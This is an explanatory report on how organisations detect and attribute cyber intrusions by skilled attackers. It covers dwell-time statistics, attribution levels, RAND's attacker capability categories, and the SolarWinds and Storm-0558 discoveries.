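# Detecting and Attributing Intrusions by Sophisticated Attackers

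## What do detecting and attributing an intrusion involve?

An intrusion is unauthorised access to an organisation's computer systems, from the moment someone first gets in until the organisation removes them. Detection means finding out that an intrusion has happened. Attribution means judging which machine was behind it, who used that machine, or which government, company or gang they worked for. Victims, the security firms they hire, police forces and intelligence agencies all take part, and each sees a different part of the evidence.

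A victim who cannot trace an attack may be unable to stop harm that is still going on, as Lin points out in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, a 2016 essay for Stanford's Hoover Institution. Nobody can punish an unknown attacker either, and without the prospect of punishment, the next one is hard to deter.

### One intrusion from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a foreign intelligence service wants the drawings of a company that designs ship engines. What the company can later find out about an intrusion depends on its telemetry, the records that computers and networks produce of their activity.

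The intruders get in on day 0 through a software flaw in the company's VPN gateway, the device through which employees reach the office network from home. Such flaws are a common way in. They account for 32% of the 2025 investigations in which Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, could identify the point of entry, according to its yearly report, *M-Trends 2026* (2026). The gateway may log a strange request or an unexpected restart, but little more. It is an edge device, meaning equipment at the boundary of a network, and such devices usually cannot run endpoint detection and response (EDR), the software that records a computer's behaviour and raises alerts. Kutscher (2026) explains in a summary of the same findings, also titled *M-Trends 2026*, that investigators who examine these devices afterwards often find few traces because the devices have little storage.

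Over the next three weeks the intruders spread. They use the gateway's own diagnostic functions to copy passing traffic, pick out an engineer's password and log in to a file server as that engineer. This step leaves more evidence. The server's login records show which account connected, when and from which address, and EDR on the server records the programs that the account started. But each entry looks like an employee at work. An alert defender might notice a login at three in the morning, or an account that suddenly reaches machines it never used. Intruders of this kind try to keep such oddities rare. Mandiant describes espionage groups that rely on tools already present in the victim's systems, use little malware and delete traces of their activity.

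Collection starts on day 60. The intruders search for drawings, copy them into one folder and compress them. If the company has switched on file auditing, the server logs every file the account opens. EDR may also record the compression program. Exfiltration, the movement of stolen data out of the victim's systems, follows from day 64 to day 75. The intruders send the archive in small pieces to a rented server abroad. Firewall records show the destination, time and volume of each transfer, but not the contents, because the intruders encrypted them.

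On day 130, a government cyber agency calls the company to warn it. The dwell time, the number of days between first entry and discovery, is 130 days, close to the median of 122 that Mandiant found for espionage cases in 2025. The agency's call is the discovery channel, the way a victim first learns of an intrusion. A victim may also learn from its own staff or tools, or from the attacker, typically through a ransom note.

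Like many organisations, the company keeps logs for 90 days, so its records now reach back only to day 40. Investigators can document the collection and the exfiltration but not the entry or the spread, and they will underestimate the dwell time if they date the intrusion from the oldest remaining trace. Kutscher warns of this gap in connection with BRICKSTORM, a hidden access program that intruders install on network devices, where dwell times have come close to 400 days.

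Without the telephone call, there might have been no investigation. Lin observes that investigations usually begin when a machine malfunctions, for example when a computer freezes or a cash machine pours out banknotes, and that nobody starts one without a clue. A spy who copies drawings may leave no such clue, because the originals stay in place and the company's machines keep working as before.

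### From traces to a named group

The investigators at the engine company now have a few indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the address of the rented server, a domain name, or the fingerprint of a malicious file (a short code computed from the file's contents). Defenders can search other networks for the same traces and block them. How long a trace stays useful depends on how easily the attacker can change it. *Indicators of Compromise* (2023), a guide from the IETF, which develops the internet's technical standards, arranges the types of trace in a pyramid. File fingerprints are at the bottom because an attacker can change them by recompiling the program. At the top are tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), the attacker's habitual ways of working. To change these, an attacker has to devise a new way of attacking.

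In the engine case, the TTPs would include stealing passwords from gateway traffic and slowly removing data in small pieces. If analysts find the same habits and some of the same infrastructure at a shipyard and a naval research institute, they may group the three intrusions into one activity cluster, a set they judge to be the work of one operator, even if they have no idea who that operator is. A threat group is a named attacker to whom analysts assign one or more clusters; those linked to a state are often called advanced persistent threats, or APTs. Analysts at the security company Trend Micro build clusters first, then use a temporary name, and only later settle on a permanent one, according to the company's *Threat Attribution Framework*.

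Analysts have no objective threshold for deciding when linked intrusions belong together. The training organisation SANS wrote in 2010 that there was not even a rule of thumb, and that the best measure was results (quoted in Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues, *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, Internet Governance Project, 2018). If a set of indicators later predicts similar intrusions, analysts have probably chosen it well. This tests whether a cluster is useful, and a cluster can pass while its operator remains unknown.

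Mandiant's lists show how cautious the practice can be. Nearly all the attackers in its overview of 2025 campaigns have only a cluster number with the prefix UNC, for "uncategorised". In one campaign, callers persuaded employees to give an outsider access to their company's cloud software, and the outsider copied the data. Extortion notes arrived much later, so Google's analysts track the theft as UNC6040 and the extortion as UNC6240. They also track the espionage cluster UNC5221 separately from the group known as Silk Typhoon, although others use the two names as synonyms. Press reports may therefore use two names for one attacker, or one name for more than one.

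### Machine, person, responsible party

Even a well-established threat group is only a label for a pattern of behaviour. Lin distinguishes three kinds of answer to the question of who is responsible for an intrusion: the machine it came from, the person who pressed the keys, and the party ultimately responsible.

Lin illustrates them with an invented attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George, a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group, has taken control of it from a keyboard in Greece. The group's head, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior operative in the FSB, Russia's security service. Two weeks earlier, Ivan told Sergey over dinner about a problem with some activity at a Defense Department facility in San Francisco, but neither mentioned computers.

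Tracing the machine takes several small steps, any of which can fail. The attacked computer holds the internet address of Karen's computer. A public register shows which internet provider the address belongs to, and a subpoena may compel the provider to name the subscriber. But the provider may have deleted the relevant log, or may share one address among many customers. If the provider names Karen, investigators still need a warrant to examine her computer, where they may find malware that periodically contacts an address in Greece. They must then repeat the process for that address under foreign law.

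Even if the trail reaches the Greek computer, it does not show who was typing, since someone else could have stolen George's login details. Lin compares this to a hit-and-run accident in which the number plate identifies the car but not the driver. In the scenario, the best evidence against George is that he asked about the San Francisco facility's security eight days before the attack, on a private Chinese forum that a US intelligence agency had infiltrated. Technical methods can sometimes single out an individual, for instance by the rhythm of their typing, but without a database that links the rhythm to a name, they show only that the same unknown person carried out two intrusions.

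Even once George is identified, it remains unclear who is to blame, and more evidence may not settle the question. Lin thinks one could make a plausible case against Greece, where George was located, China, the crime group or Russia. Ivan gave no order. Grindal and colleagues, following the cyber-conflict scholar Jason Healey, note that states can employ hackers, contract the work out, encourage it or just permit it, and each implies a different degree of responsibility. Two governments could agree on every fact about George and still disagree about Russia, because there is no settled convention on how much involvement makes a state responsible. Rid and Buchanan (2015), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, go further and argue that attribution in general "is what states make of it".

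One case shows all three levels. In 2013 Mandiant accused Unit 61398 of the Chinese army of running a long espionage campaign by a group that Mandiant called APT1.

- For the machines, it had blocks of internet addresses registered to providers in Shanghai, and remote connections that mostly used a Chinese keyboard setting.
- For the people, it had online personas. Grindal and colleagues write that it linked one of them, "ugly gorilla", to a real man, Wang Dong; Lin stresses that Mandiant was confident about the personas and much less so about the names behind them.
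- For the responsible party, it relied on fit: the unit's mission, resources and location matched the group's, and the victims were in industries that China had marked as strategic.

Mandiant had high confidence in the conclusion but acknowledged one alternative, that a secret, well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers had been doing the same work just outside the unit's gates. That is far-fetched, but technical evidence alone could not exclude it.

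A network administrator needs to identify only the machine to block an attack. A prosecutor needs to identify a person, and a government considering sanctions needs to identify the responsible party.

### Why detection and attribution come apart

Defenders detect an intrusion mostly from evidence inside the victim's network, where they look for departures from normal activity. The evidence for attributing it is mostly in other victims' networks, on servers that the attacker rents, or in intercepted conversations, so either problem can be solved without the other.

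A victim may be certain that someone broke in without knowing who. According to Mandiant, at least four separate clusters were probably exploiting a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a widely used business platform, in early 2025, before SAP released a fix in April. Six more exploited it afterwards. A company that found signs on its server that the flaw had been exploited had detected an intrusion, but it could not tell from the method of entry which of at least ten clusters was responsible.

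The reverse also happens. Lin describes how agencies install monitoring equipment in advance on networks that an adversary might use. Such equipment reportedly helped the United States attribute the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures to North Korea. In the engine case, an agency monitoring the rented server could have seen the drawings arrive on day 64 and known whose server it was, more than two months before the company suspected anything. The agency would then decide whether and when to warn the company, and it may not want to reveal what it can see.

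### How capable is the attacker?

How hard an intrusion is to detect or attribute depends heavily on the intruder's skill and resources. The most useful scale for these comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND on how to prevent the theft of model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are enough to run a copy of it. The report defines five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions and applies the same scale to protecting research secrets.

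| Attackers | Category | Comparable to | Budget for the operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunists: amateurs | OC1 | One person with some security expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| Opportunists: professionals | OC2 | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| Criminal groups, and insiders | OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
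| Ordinary state operations | OC4 | 100 people from varied professions, for a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| The most capable states, on their top priorities | OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The categories describe operations, so one attacker can appear in several. If a skilled criminal group launches a low-effort attack across the internet, that operation counts as OC2. A leading cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserves OC5 for a handful of targets. RAND treats the boundaries as thresholds on a continuum, with each category including the abilities of those below it. Insiders fit the scale least well. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and expertise than a crime syndicate but already has access, and RAND put the two in the same category because robust defence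 against either costs about the same.

A security level is a claim about prevention. An SL3 system can likely thwart OC3 attackers. The wording for SL5 is weaker, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. Neither definition covers whether the defender would notice a successful attack.

AI has made the headcounts a less reliable guide than they were in 2024. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* revisited a set of hacking exercises that people had generally struggled with, even with help from 2025's chatbots. An AI agent, Claude Code, solved every exercise in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. Exercises are easier than attacking a defended network, but one person with such agents may now be able to do what used to take a team. The scale still applies because RAND defined each category by comparable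 capability, so an operation as capable as ten professionals belongs in OC3 however few people run it.

The evidence is weaker for attackers at the top of the scale than for those at the bottom. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do but disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5. Many of the national security specialists among them said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Any estimate based on detected operations will therefore understate how active and able the most capable attackers are.

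## How long do intruders stay before they are discovered?

In half of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim found out within 14 days. This median dwell time was up from 11 days in 2024 and 10 in 2023. Dwell time varies greatly with what the intruders want. The median was 9 days in ransomware cases, where criminals encrypt the victim's files and demand payment. It was 122 days both in espionage cases and in cases of North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false or stolen identities and earn money for the regime. Several of those workers went unnoticed for more than a year.

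Individual cases range widely around these medians. Mandiant gives a breakdown for ransomware and for all cases together, but not for espionage or IT workers.

| Cases | Median (days) | Up to a week | 8 to 30 days | 31 days to 6 months | 6 to 12 months | Over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2025 | 14 | 41.5% | 20.1% | 26.7% | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| Ransomware, 2025 | 9 | 48.1% | 29.6% | 18.5% | 3.7% | 0% |
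| All except ransomware, 2025 | not given | 40.5% | 18.7% | 27.9% | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| All, 2018 | 78 | 15% | 16% | 36% | 13% | 19% |

Very long stays have become rarer among discovered intrusions, but they still occur. The longest in Mandiant's 2015 report was 2,982 days, more than eight years, according to *The Blue Team Myth* (2015), a blog post on incident response.

### How investigators compute dwell time

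Investigators usually know the day of discovery but have to estimate the day of first entry. They use the date of the oldest trace of the attacker they can still find, which the trade publication SecurityWeek calls the "assumed initial intrusion".

As at the engine company, missing logs make the measured dwell time too short, and EDR may not supply the missing records. According to Mandiant, EDR products often keep alerts for 180 days or more but detailed telemetry for only 7 to 30. Attackers can also tamper with the evidence. In recent investigations, Mandiant found that a suspected state-sponsored group had removed login records and altered file timestamps. These errors mostly affect long intrusions, because almost any log covers a ten-day stay.

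The count stops at discovery, so it excludes the time the victim then needs to remove the intruders. It is also somewhat unclear whose arrival starts the count, because in 9% of the 2025 cases one criminal group broke in and another took over the access. The distinction matters less than it once did, since the median time between the first group's entry and the second group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

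Mandiant reports the median stay for each year's cases, meaning that half of the stays were longer. Because a median is insensitive to extremes, a stay of 15 days and a stay of eight years have the same effect on a median of 14 days.

### Why the median fell

The yearly medians have fallen by more than 95% since Mandiant began to publish them.

| Year | Median (days) | Year | Median (days) | Year | Median (days) |
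|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | 2016 | 99 | 2021 | 21 |
| 2012 | 243 | 2017 | 101 | 2022 | 16 |
| 2013 | 229 | 2018 | 78 | 2023 | 10 |
| 2014 | 205 | 2019 | 56 | 2024 | 11 |
| 2015 | 146 | 2020 | 24 | 2025 | 14 |

The median time to discovery may have fallen because defenders have become much faster, or because ransomware makes up a larger share of cases. Ransomware crews reveal themselves when they demand payment, and their attacks are short however good the victim's defences are. A larger share of these attacks therefore lowers the median even if detection stays the same.

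The median time intruders stay before discovery can fall because ransomware makes up more of the cases, even if each kind of attack lasts as long as before. Suppose a firm investigates 100 cases a year. In the first year, 60 are quiet thefts that last 100 days and 40 are ransomware attacks that last 5, so the median is 100 days. In the second year, 40 are thefts and 60 are ransomware attacks, so the median is 5 days. Something like this may have happened in 2020, when the global median fell from 56 days to 24. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Attacker Dwell Time Drops to Just 24 Days* reported that a surge in ransomware may have influenced the figure.

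Ransomware cannot explain the whole decline, though. It accounted for only 13% of Mandiant's cases in 2025, and dwell times in the other 87% had nearly the same distribution as in the total. Of these other cases, 59% were discovered within a month, compared with 62% of all cases, so their median must also be between 8 and 30 days. Dwell times also fell among victims who discovered the intrusion themselves rather than learning of it from a ransom note, from a median of 56 days in 2015 to 9 in 2025.

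Some of that improvement is probably real, but attackers have also sped up, which can shorten dwell times even if defenders get no better at detecting them. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), a report on the security company's own cases, attributes its short dwell times both to attackers moving faster and to many defenders noticing them sooner.

The rise from 11 days to 14 in 2025 seems to reflect the opposite change in the mix of cases. Mandiant attributes it largely to espionage and North Korean IT workers. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attackers it encountered, up from 8% in 2024, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. These percentages count groups rather than cases, so they are only suggestive. Mandiant's announcement of the findings gives a different explanation, that attackers are getting better at evading defences. The distribution of stays supports this only weakly.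 The share lasting between one and six months, where a typical espionage or IT-worker case would fall, grew from 23.9% to 26.7%, but the share lasting longer than six months shrank from 13.4% to 11.6%. However, if attackers did get better at hiding in 2025, many of their intrusions would still be undiscovered and therefore missing from the data.

Changes of a day or two in the median mean little. Mandiant (2025) called the rise from 10 to 11 days in 2024 the first increase since the series began, although its own figures include an earlier one, from 99 to 101 days in 2017. The 2026 edition describes a jump from 11 to 25 days in cases where the victim heard of the intrusion from outside, but the 11-day figure apparently includes cases where the attackers themselves told the victim. Without those cases, the 2024 median was 26 days, according to a summary by Google Cloud, Mandiant's parent.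 A chart in the 2026 edition also gives 26 days for 2025, so there may have been no change on a like-for-like basis.

### Other firms' cases

Sophos found a median of only three days in 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. Its customers differ from Mandiant's, with 84% of the cases coming from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees and more than half from those with 250 or fewer. Within Sophos's data, the median also varied with prior monitoring. It was two days for customers whose networks Sophos already monitored around the clock, who accounted for about 69% of the cases. For those that called for help after something had gone wrong, it was five days, or six if ransomware is excluded.

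An older comparison supports the same conclusion. Trustwave, another security firm, reported medians of 86 days for 2014, 80.5 for 2015 and 49 for 2016. *The Blue Team Myth* quotes the first figure, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Median Dwell Time for Hackers Drops to 49 Days* (2017) gives the other two. Mandiant's medians for the same years were roughly twice as long, at 205, 146 and 99 days, but they also fell. A downward trend in two sets of clients is better evidence than either firm's figure for a given year, which depends as much on who hires the firm as on how long intruders stay.

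A breach can do serious harm even when the dwell time is short. SecurityWeek noted that dwell time in Mandiant's 2021 figures had no consistent correlation with the effect of a breach. In the Sophos cases, attackers typically took data out a little over three days after the attack began, and less than two hours before anyone detected them. In the *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) by Unit 42, the incident-response arm of Palo Alto Networks, the fastest quarter of intrusions took data out within 72 minutes, so a defender who found such an intruder on the second day would be too late to prevent the theft.

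### Intrusions that nobody has found

Dwell time can be measured only for intrusions that someone has discovered. Every median quoted so far therefore omits undiscovered intrusions, both those still in progress and those in which the intruders took what they wanted and left unnoticed.

Nobody has a list of undiscovered intrusions, so the median cannot be corrected for them without at least an estimate of their number and length. Medical researchers face a milder form of this problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, because nobody knows how long those patients will survive. Statisticians call such observations censored and can allow for them, because they know how many of these patients there are and how long each has lived so far.

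Dwell-time figures are also hard to interpret because they lag behind the intrusions they measure. Mandiant's figures for 2025 cover intrusions investigated that year, some of which began years earlier. An intrusion that began in 2025 and is discovered in 2027 will appear in later figures, if at all, so a wave of new espionage barely changes the statistics at first. Better detection can even make the figures look worse. If a government publishes the traces of a spying tool and dozens of companies then find that it has been in their networks for three years, recorded dwell times rise.

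The discovered cases are also a selected sample, because a firm counts only the cases it is hired to handle. Unit 42 describes its more than 750 cases in 2025 as ones that had escalated until the client's security team called for backup. A company that catches an intruder in the first hour seldom needs outside help, so the data omit some very short stays. An intelligence service that finds a spy in its own network will probably not call a commercial firm either, so the data may also omit some very long ones.

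Missing records can exclude more cases. Sophos left out incidents that its analysts could not clarify sufficiently. It also reports that log retention problems had doubled in a year, largely because of firewalls that kept records for seven days by default, and in some cases for 24 hours. A long intrusion is harder to reconstruct than a short one when records are missing, so long stays may be disproportionately excluded.

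### A worked example

The median stay can be short even when many spies are present. Suppose that criminals break into a group of organisations 100 times a year and stay for 10 days each time, while spies break in 10 times a year and stay for 400 days, about the average in the BRICKSTORM cases. Suppose for now that defenders eventually find every intrusion. Of the 110 intrusions discovered each year, 100 lasted 10 days, so the median is 10 days.

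The number of intruders inside on an average day is the number who arrive per day multiplied by the days each one stays, a rule that queueing theorists call Little's law:

- Criminals: 100 ÷ 365 × 10 ≈ 2.7
- Spies: 10 ÷ 365 × 400 ≈ 11.0

About 3 criminals and 11 spies are inside at any moment. Spies make up 9% of the cases in the yearly statistics but about 80% of the intruders present. If the spies got better at hiding and stayed for 800 days, 22 would be inside at any moment, but the median stay for all intruders would still be 10 days.

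If there are also five espionage intrusions a year that nobody ever finds, and the spies leave on their own after 1,000 days, they add 5 ÷ 365 × 1,000 ≈ 13.7 intruders to the number inside on an average day. That brings the total to about 27, half of whom will never appear in any statistic. Even if they were counted, the median stay would still be 10 days, because 100 of the 115 intrusions lasted 10 days, but the mean would rise from 45 days to 87. If these spies never left, the number inside would grow by five every year without limit.

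The numbers in the example are invented, but Mandiant's real distribution is lopsided in the same way. Stays of more than six months made up 11.6% of its 2025 cases. Even if each of these had lasted the minimum for its band in the table, and each shorter stay the maximum, the long stays would account for more than a third of all the days intruders spent inside. The true share is probably much higher. The median is a reasonable starting point for a company estimating how quickly it might catch the next intruder, but a poor guide to who may already be in its network.

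### Do more skilled attackers stay longer?

Mandiant sorts its cases by what the attackers wanted, so the gap between 9 days for ransomware and 122 for espionage is not a reliable measure of skill, and it doesn't show that ransomware crews belong at OC3 on RAND's scale and state spies at OC4. A ransomware crew has to reveal itself to be paid, while a spy usually gains by staying in the network, where discovery ends the operation.

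The North Korean IT workers are the best evidence that motive by itself affects how long intruders stay. Their median stay was the same as in the espionage cases, though they got in by applying for jobs. As employees, they have legitimate accounts and a reason to use them, and they want to collect their wages for as long as possible. Ordinary criminals can also be patient. In the Asia-Pacific region, where the median rose from 6 days to 15 in 2025, Mandiant found financially motivated attackers who had studied their victims for months before diverting payments.

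Sorting intruders by motive is also difficult. Mandiant counts six North Korean groups as financially motivated although they raise money for a government, and it could not determine the motive of 37% of the groups it encountered. Sophos could not attribute 84% of its data-theft cases to any known attacker. Many of those intruders took the data without contacting the victim, so it is hard to say whether they were thieves or spies.

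The data indicate that, among discovered intrusions, those by attackers who want to remain hidden last many times longer than those by attackers who want a ransom. They are not enough to estimate a dwell time for each of RAND's categories, and they include no evidence about OC5. An espionage case enters the statistics only after the spies make a mistake or someone else exposes them. If the most careful operations escape discovery more often than the rest, the 122-day median comes disproportionately from the less careful ones.

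## How do victims find out that they were breached?

In 52% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim's own staff or tools detected the breach first. An outside party, such as the police, a security company or a business partner, warned the victim first in 34% of cases. In the other 14%, the attackers announced themselves, usually with a ransom note.

| Cases, 2025 | Own staff or tools | Outside party | Attacker |
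|---|---|---|---|
| All, share | 52% | 34% | 14% |
| Ransomware, share | 41% | 15% | 44% |
| All except ransomware, share | 53% | 37% | 10% |
| All, median dwell time | 9 days | 25 days | 7 days |
| Ransomware, median dwell time | 12 days | 8 days | 5 days |

Mandiant's worldwide figures don show separately how victims of espionage found out. The closest substitute is its figures for intrusions without ransomware, though these still include extortion over stolen data. In 10% of these intrusions, the attackers made themselves known. Victims found 59% of the rest themselves and learned of the other 41% from outsiders. The outside share is probably higher for espionage, because intrusions that outsiders reveal tend to have lasted longer, and espionage intrusions also tend to last longer.

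Victims who discovered ransomware intruders themselves took 12 days to do so, compared with 5 days for victims who found out from the attackers. This is probably because fast attackers encrypt the files before anyone notices, so the intrusions that victims discover themselves are mostly slower ones.

The share of breaches that victims discovered internally rose from 43% in 2024 to 52%, which Mandiant interprets as a sign that organisations see more of what happens in their networks. That may be right, but the share also climbed from 6% in 2011 to 62% in 2017 before falling to 37% in 2022, and it depends partly on the mix of cases, as the median dwell time does.

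### Alerts and threat hunting

An alert begins with a rule, for example that no account should log in from two countries within an hour. Security software checks each new record against the rule and puts any violation in a queue. An analyst then sets the alert's priority, looks at what else the account did around that time and, if in doubt, asks the employee who uses the account.

Most alerts have innocent causes, which makes real intrusions hard to spot. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees who each replace their phone every three years. They register about 1,000 new phones a year to receive login codes. If an intruder registers one more, an analyst who approves every phone without asking will be right 99.9% of the time. AI can help sort alerts, as it did in an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

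Threat hunting starts without an alert. Hunters assume that an intruder is already inside, work out what traces the intruder would leave, and search stored telemetry for those traces. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) recommends stack ranking, or sorting records by how common they are. Hunters might list every program that starts automatically on the company's computers and count how many machines run each one. A program on 5,000 machines is probably standard software, while one on only two deserves a closer look. The method can still miss an intruder who stays on an edge device.

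### Warnings from outside

Security firms that warn a victim have usually learned of the breach by investigating an intrusion at another organization. The firm collects indicators of compromise from that intrusion, searches its other customers' telemetry for them, and contacts any customer with a match. It may also publish the indicators so that everyone else can search for them.

Online service providers can also search their own logs, which cover all their customers. Sometimes only the provider has any evidence. Mandiant found that several espionage groups, one of which overlaps with the Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon, broke into service providers to steal data from the providers' customers.

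Government agencies often discover breaches by investigating the attackers. They may seize or monitor a server that the attackers rent, or get inside the attackers' network, as Dutch intelligence did with a Russian group. The server's records contain the internet addresses of machines it has communicated with. Officials work out which organisations those addresses belong to and find someone to call. To protect the source, they may pass on little more than an address and a date, which the victim must look up in its own logs.

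Victims can also find out when their stolen data is offered for sale. A seller posts a sample on a criminal forum, where a researcher or journalist may recognise whose it is and contact the company. Staff compare the sample with their own database, looking for records that exist nowhere else. A match shows that the data is real, but it may have leaked from a supplier that held a copy.

The most obvious warning is a ransom note. The ransomware Akira, for example, leaves a file called "akira_readme.txt" in the folders it has encrypted. Extortionists who copy data without encrypting anything have to contact the victim another way, and they may wait before doing so. In August 2025, intruders broke into companies through Oracle E-Business Suite, a platform for finance and other business functions. They didn't send the victims extortion emails until September.

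An attacker who wants a secret copy of the data has no reason to send a ransom note or offer the data for sale, so the victim won't learn of the breach that way. Outside warnings are also less likely, because if the stolen copy never circulates, outsiders can learn of the theft only from traces of the intrusion in a provider's logs, on the attacker's servers or at another victim. If the attacker targets only one organisation and uses newly rented servers, outsiders may find no traces, and the victim must rely on its own alerts and threat hunting.

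### SolarWinds: an unexpected phone

In late November 2020 FireEye, the security company that then owned Mandiant, received an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone for login codes. Mandia (2021) told Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* that such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out. FireEye's security team asked the employee anyway. The employee had not registered the phone, so someone else must have been in the network.

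More than 100 FireEye employees investigated for weeks, almost around the clock. They found that the intruders had targeted the tools FireEye uses to imitate attackers when testing its customers' defences. The intruders also looked for specific information and people, and used methods designed to defeat forensic examination. FireEye concluded that a foreign intelligence service was responsible, based on these findings and on a combination of techniques it had never seen before. Fortune (2020) reported that the intruders had connected from two dozen internet addresses in the United States that nobody had previously linked to an attack, so a search for known indicators would not have helped much.

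FireEye announced the theft on December 8 and released more than 500 countermeasures against its own stolen tools, but it still did not know how the intruders had got in. The earliest trace dated from spring 2020 and led to a system connected to SolarWinds's Orion software, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. After exhausting almost every other lead, the investigators decompiled Orion into readable code. Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020) quotes Charles Carmakal of Mandiant as saying they looked through 50,000 lines. In Orion's software updates they found hidden code that delivered malware, which they named SUNBURST.

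FireEye told SolarWinds about the breach on December 12 and published indicators of compromise the next day so that other Orion customers could check their networks. It then worked with Microsoft and GoDaddy to trigger a kill switch in the SUNBURST malware. This made the malware nearly useless but did not remove intruders who had already moved further into a victim's network.

CyberScoop reported that the spies had breached nine US government agencies and roughly 100 companies. According to Mandia, the victims did not know until law enforcement or a business partner told them. In statistics like Mandiant's, FireEye's case would count as an internal discovery and most of the others as outside warnings, even though those warnings resulted from FireEye's discovery. The 34% of victims who heard from outsiders may therefore still have depended on an alert defender, which in some cases was another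 victim.

### Storm-0558: odd access to mailboxes

When someone logs in to Microsoft's cloud email, an identity system issues a digital pass, called a token, and signs it with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature and opens the mailbox. By spring 2023, a group linked to the Chinese state, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had obtained one of these keys and could sign its own tokens. The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how the mail service checked tokens meant that it also opened the mailboxes of companies and governments essentially anywhere in the world. The intruders did not need a password or have to install anything on a victim's computer.

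The US State Department was the first to notice the intruders who breached Microsoft Exchange Online in 2023. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts who interviewed both Microsoft and the victims. The department paid for a premium licence that included MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes. Its security staff had used the log to list all the applications that normally opened mailboxes, and had written rules, including one called "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when something departed from the pattern.

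On June 15 the security staff detected anomalies in access to the mail system, and the next day, a Friday, an analyst saw several Big Yellow Taxi alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had produced false alarms before. The staff rated the alerts as moderate but investigated and contacted Microsoft that day. By Monday they had established that intruders had accessed six accounts, some belonging to people preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing. A team from CISA, the US cyber defence agency, was already hunting for threats in the department's network, but it was the alert that exposed this intrusion.

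Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and took ten days to realise that the intruders were forging tokens. After it withdrew the signing key, its own systems stopped using it, so any further use had to come from the intruders. This helped Microsoft identify victims in its logs. It counted 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts. The intruders had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

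Other victims could do little to check what Microsoft told them. The Commerce Department heard from Microsoft on June 23 and at first learned that the intruders had taken data on June 21. Logs later showed that they had been in its email since June 6. Commerce did not have the premium licence. Microsoft switched on the extra logging but could not supply records it had never collected. Victims in Britain had no such logs either. On Microsoft's initial advice, the country's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices, mistakenly believing that the intruders were stealing tokens from them.

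Nobody noticed the theft of the key itself. Microsoft learned that the thieves had a copy only because they used it against a customer that was watching its mailboxes closely. Microsoft then investigated 46 hypotheses about how the key was stolen. In September 2023 it wrote that the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. It soon realised that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the thieves had taken the key.

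### Warnings that victims ignored

Microsoft then had to warn people whose accounts the intruders had entered. It sent text messages, emails and pop-up notices, but some victims told the FBI that they had taken these for spam. Congressman Don Bacon received an email telling him to change his password. He thought it looked fraudulent, so he changed the password without using the link. This was sensible, but it gave no protection because the intruders did not need his password. A month later, the FBI told him what had happened.

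The law slowed the warnings further. Microsoft could not simply tell a government agency which of its employees' personal accounts had been breached, so it recommended that the government get a warrant for the names. It gave the FBI a list of affected US accounts on July 10, more than three weeks after the State Department's call. The FBI had heard that people were ignoring Microsoft's messages, so it arranged for its field offices and other agencies to notify every account owner it had identified.

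The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended an alert modelled on the "amber alerts" that US authorities send when a child is abducted. It would appear on a victim's phone as a message from the operating system. The Board also wanted cloud companies to check that victims of serious intrusions had received the warning.

### Luck, logging and skill

Both discoveries involved some luck, but each also depended on something hard to replace, which at FireEye was the investigators' skill. Many companies could have set up an alert for newly registered phones and asked the employee about the new one. An ordinary company might then have removed the phone, changed the password and closed the case. FireEye had 17 years of records from other intrusions to compare with this one, and staff who could take a supplier's software apart. The spies were unlucky or overconfident in breaking into a company whose business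 is investigating spies. This account comes from FireEye, which had an interest in presenting an embarrassing breach as a feat of detection, but the scale of what it found is not in doubt.

The State Department depended more on unusual logging, which required a premium licence. Few if any of the other victims had bought that licence, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. The licence alone would not have been enough to reveal the breach, because few organisations with the log analysed it in detail. The department's detection rules drew on three years of experience with suspicious access to mailboxes.

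The victims were lucky in Storm-0558's choice of targets, but the detection itself depended less on chance. CISA re-created the attack as far as it could without the stolen key, and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the MailItemsAccessed log. The same log has since exposed other state intrusions into Microsoft's email service, so the method is repeatable. But if Storm-0558 had not targeted the State Department, the other victims would probably have noticed nothing for much longer.

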